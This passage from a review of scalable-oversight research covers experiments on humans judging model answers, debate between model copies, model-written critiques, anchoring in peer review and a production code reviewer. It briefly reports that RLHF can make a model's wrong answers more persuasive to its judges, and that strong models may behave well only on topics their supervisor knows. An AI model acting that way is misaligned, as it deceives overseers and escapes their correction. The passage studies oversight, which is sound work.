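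The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. On those questions, people who had read both sides were more accurate (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss when the model was right. The model got a quarter of the questions wrong, so if both groups were equally accurate on the rest, the 4-point overall gap would mean a gap of about 16 points on those it got wrong. But this analysis was exploratory, and the effect did not recur in the second experiment, which used a different kind of help.

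Reading both arguments also made people more sceptical in general. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's answer had risen about threefold, compared with about fivefold for the others. There was no significant evidence that they had become better at telling when to be sceptical.

Each of the 192 participants faced exactly one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 12, the person had learned nothing useful, meant to give the opposite answer, already knew the answer or looked it up. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, in which questioning the model exposed a contradiction or produced information that led to the right answer. A model that made the same mistake consistently would be harder to catch this way.

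### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people more time and an independent source of information. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 wrote to help people evaluate its answer.

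| Help provided | People | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and its list of points to check | About half of the 106 | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer only | About half of the 106 | 74% |
| None, only web research | 10 | 73% |

The list of points made no significant difference overall. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those who had the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared in the second wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer. The list also made people less likely to accept GPT-4's correct answers, without making them less likely to accept its wrong ones.

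Poor suggestions may be part of the reason. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to help a non-expert. But whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, the experts found at least one point on the list that could have led towards the error.

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and checking them can make the whole answer seem reliable. Someone who looked up the ibuprofen answer would find that people should take ibuprofen with food and that rest and ice are good for a sprain, but neither search would show that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin.

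The ten people who worked without AI were as accurate on average as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that working without AI is better, but it gives no sign that seeing the model's answer helped.

The researchers also tried to use the best overseers' work as training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two top scorers had researched their questions. The fine-tuned model produced similar records for 362 other questions, but GPT-4o was no more accurate with these records than when asked directly. In the first experiment, the researchers had put participants' conversations into GPT-3.5's prompt and told it to imitate their questioning. Conversations from the best of the 192 participants raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, just short of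 the researchers' target of a 10-point gain. A model may therefore learn little from records of good oversight if they show the steps someone took but not the knowledge behind them.

Neither experiment trained the model to persuade its overseers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval can unintentionally make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who judge them.

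### What people knew that the model did not

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reported more hopeful results than these. People who consulted a model did better than people alone or the model alone on MMLU, a set of factual questions with four options, and QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions.

People could have beaten the model on MMLU without judging any of its arguments. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. A model gets 70% right, and its errors are independent of what the person knows. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the others, the pair will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. This advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

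Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the 2022 data. On MMLU, people exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one (3.6 and 5.8 in a replication). The shorter conversations are consistent with people either knowing the answer or quickly accepting the model's. But hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more errors, so the pattern does not prove that people used the strategy. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where the human advantage remains unexplained.

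### Hearing both sides

A larger set of experiments from October 2026 is more favourable to opposing arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, people chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and chose again. For comparison, other people questioned a single copy that had to defend one statement, whether or not it was true.

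The debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, for three reasons:

- People who read the debates started below 50%. If they had chosen at random afterwards, accuracy would have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the gain.
- The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, 57.6% is not clearly above chance or above the other group's 48.8%.
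- The single adviser had to argue for a false statement half of the time, so trusting it was no better than guessing. A real model is usually right, and debate would have to beat trusting it.

Recchia and colleagues used the harder comparison, in which the model gives the answer it favours. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which human judges with an oversight method had beaten people who only consulted a modern frontier model in this way. The debate experiments do not provide such a test.

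Carro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with language models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers one explanation for such mixed results. A strong model solved programming contest problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model wrote a critique agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. A single critique worked about as well as a debate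 with rebuttals.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critique's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to make these conditions more than a plausible hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for them before relying on critiques, but measuring whether a critic is better than a judge requires problems with known answers.

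### Four reviewers and one critique

Sharing a critique can also make people agree without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), four researchers rated a conference paper using a detailed critique that ChatGPT had written without a score. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, whereas the conference's own four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

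Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored the ratings, pulling everyone towards the same point. Two of the four researchers never opened the paper. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved the quality of their work.

This illustrates anchoring but cannot establish it, because it involved only one paper and four people. The team had also chosen the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, so a new group would probably have agreed more even without a critique. The critique also did not determine the score, since ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when it rated it from the same critique.

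If anchoring is common, it would undermine the usual checks on training data. Agreement filters like HelpSteer3's rely on annotators judging independently. Annotators anchored by the same critique would tend to agree, so their labels would easily pass such a filter even when the critique was wrong.

The AAAI-26 conference ran a much larger trial, producing AI reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes questionnaires on whether the AI reviews raised important points the human reviews had omitted. The answers measure opinion, and participants in the smaller study also felt that their work had improved.

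### A code reviewer in daily use

OpenAI has used model-written critiques on a far larger scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that is part of the company's Codex coding models. It automatically reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole codebase and run programs.

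The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The aim is for each comment to have a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false

Here C_saved is the loss a correct comment avoids, C_check is the effort of checking it, and C_false is the further harm from a false alarm. Suppose these are worth 60, 5 and 10 minutes. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct is worth 48 − 5 − 2, or 41 minutes. At a 20% chance, it is worth 12 − 5 − 8, or −1 minute, so the reviewer should leave it out. A comment that saves only 2 minutes by catching a typing error is not worth making even if it is certainly correct.

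This reasoning depends on how well the developer can check a comment. An overseer who knows little about the subject takes longer to check comments and is harmed more by false alarms, so the reviewer should make even fewer of them. But leaving out uncertain comments could remove the only warning of a serious fault. The formula allows for this if C_saved is large enough and someone can estimate it.

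Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for models that check code during training. False alarms don't take up human time there, so the priority can be catching as many errors as possible. They therefore advise against using the same model for both jobs.

Authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a further code change. More than 80% of reactions to comments are positive.

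Whether an author changes the code after a comment does not prove whether the comment was right. An author may accept a mistaken comment because it sounds convincing, or make a harmless change because that is quicker than arguing. Accepting a comment also takes little effort, since authors often have Codex make the change. The figures also leave out bugs that the reviewer missed. OpenAI reports that fewer changes have needed bug fixes later, which is better evidence, but it gives no figures or comparison group. A trial that randomly withheld comments from some changes and then counted later bugs would be more informative.

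The team also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had confirmed. It found many of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation it took to write the code, which supports the idea that checking is easier than generating. But it found fewer of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people. The test also excluded bugs that no one had noticed. Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that models often fail to refute subtly wrong programs even when they can write correct ones.

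OpenAI's reviewer mainly helps with the volume of code to review, since a developer who reads a comment can usually investigate the code and run it. This may be why *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still reports no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The reviewer counts as an exception only if "scalable oversight" covers any automated check, rather than just methods that help a weaker overseer judge a stronger model.

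### A weaker model as the critic

In the work discussed so far, the overseer has to reach a verdict. Jin and colleagues propose a less demanding role, in which a weak model only has to point a stronger one in a useful direction. A critic might not know that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, but could still write, "Check whether this is safe with the patient's other medicines." That comment may be enough if the stronger model knows about the interaction.

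In a test that involved no training, the weak model critiqued each draft and the strong model revised it. For science questions and precise instructions, the strong model was Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and the critic was a smaller version (3.8 billion). With one draft per question, critiques raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

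The gains looked larger with more drafts, but each revision requires another full answer. The next table accounts for these extra answers. In it, a question counts as solved if any final answer is correct. The mathematics results use Qwen3 models.

| Test | 16 answers, no critiques | 8 drafts and 8 revisions | 16 drafts and 16 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 83.8% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
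| IFEval | 77.8% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 86.7% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

When the strong model gave 16 full answers in each case, the critiques gave a small advantage in science, a large one in instruction following and none in mathematics. All of these figures depend on someone being able to recognise the correct answer among the candidates.

Much of the IFEval gain probably came from having a second attempt. The researchers picked out critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where any existed, and reused them on all 16 drafts. The score was still 88.0%, compared with 77.8% without critiques. In science, the score was 83.3% with the harmful critiques and 92.4% with the most helpful ones, so the content of the critique mattered there. But the researchers needed the correct answers to tell helpful critiques from harmful ones.

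### Learning to answer as if criticised

On-policy critique distillation trains the strong model to do without the critic. It works in rounds:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model critiques each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer using the critique. A critique stays in the training data only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.
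4. The strong model rereads its original answer with the critique in view, which changes the probability it gives to each possible next token. Training teaches the model to give similar probabilities without seeing the critique.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

For each answer, the loss is:

L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here x is the question, f is the critique, and y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. The KL divergence compares the model's probabilities without and with the critique.

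Suppose the answer so far is "You can take". Without the critique, the model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.6 and "paracetamol" 0.4. With it, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. This token adds 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75, to the loss. If training changes the probabilities without the critique to 0.2 and 0.8, the token adds only about 0.04. The correction comes from the strong model's own knowledge, which the critique only prompts it to use.

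On IFEval, training raised Phi-4's average accuracy from 61.6% to 68.7%, and the gain lasted to the end of training. The result for science questions is much weaker. A 4-billion-parameter model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 questions after six rounds, but fell back to 39.3% after ten. Its average over the ten rounds was 40.5%. The reported result is from the best round, which was picked using the same questions used to measure the gain.

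### The missing answer key

The filter in step 3 of Jin and colleagues' method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, so it requires an answer key or a program that can check the answer. Both experiments had one. The hardest oversight problems have neither, although Jin and colleagues present the method as a way to supervise models when reliable labels may be unavailable.

A developer who has the correct answers could use them to train the strong model directly, for example with GRPO, without the weak critic. The researchers did not compare the two approaches, so it is unknown whether the critiques add anything beyond the answer key.

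The filter also does not require the revision to be better than the original, so a critique of an already correct answer can pass if the revision stays correct and the critique seems useful.

Without an answer key, developers could filter critiques using a reward model or a person's judgement of the revised answer, but the method would then depend on the kind of judgement it was meant to avoid. A weak overseer might keep critiques that only made the answer longer or more confident.

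It also relies on the strong model to use its knowledge honestly when a critique prompts it to. Jin and colleagues cite *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which strong models behaved well on subjects their weak supervisor knew about but remained misaligned on others. The overseer cannot detect this with a vague critique.

### Critiques of critiques

If an answer is too hard to judge, judging a critique of it might be easier, because the critique already picks out the important points. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of critiques of critiques, and so on. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators, and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five exams or parts of exams.

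Some people answered the questions directly. Others critiqued a pair of those answers and then gave their own. At the next level, people read two answers and two critiques before answering. Each level uses work from the levels below, so the researchers also took majority votes among critiques, using about the same total effort.

| Task | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
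|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but critiques of critiques beat the vote by only 0 to 4 points, or fewer than three of the 64 questions. People were also faster at the higher level in four of the five tasks, and at least as confident in all of them. Their times exclude the work of producing the answers and critiques they read. Their confidence is not good evidence that judging is easier, since people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment grew more confident in wrong answers.

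In the experiment closest to scalable oversight, the same people judged answers, critiques and critiques of critiques written by Qwen2.5 models. The mathematics and English questions were ones that most of these people found too hard. The table shows how often they chose the right answer after reading each level.

| Task and model | Working alone | After answers | After critiques | After critiques of critiques |
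|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the models' answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy in three cases and lowered it in one, while adding another level lowered it in three and raised it in one. Most of these changes amount to a few questions, so they may be due to chance. The evidence does not show that judging keeps getting easier at each level.

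People were usually more accurate than the models whose work they had just read. After reading two answers, for example, they were 1.6 to 7 points more accurate. This is encouraging, but the researchers had removed every question that a model always got wrong, so people had a chance of seeing the right answer to each remaining question. That may not be true of the hardest problems.

Wen and colleagues also had models do all the judging, and in most tests critiques at any level struggled to beat the models' first answers. The results for Qwen2.5 14B suggest this was because the model's accuracy depended heavily on whether the answers it critiqued were correct. Its own answer was correct 98.4% of the time when it critiqued two correct answers, 55.5% when one was wrong, and 1.1% when both were wrong. Two further levels of critique raised that last figure only to 1.3%.
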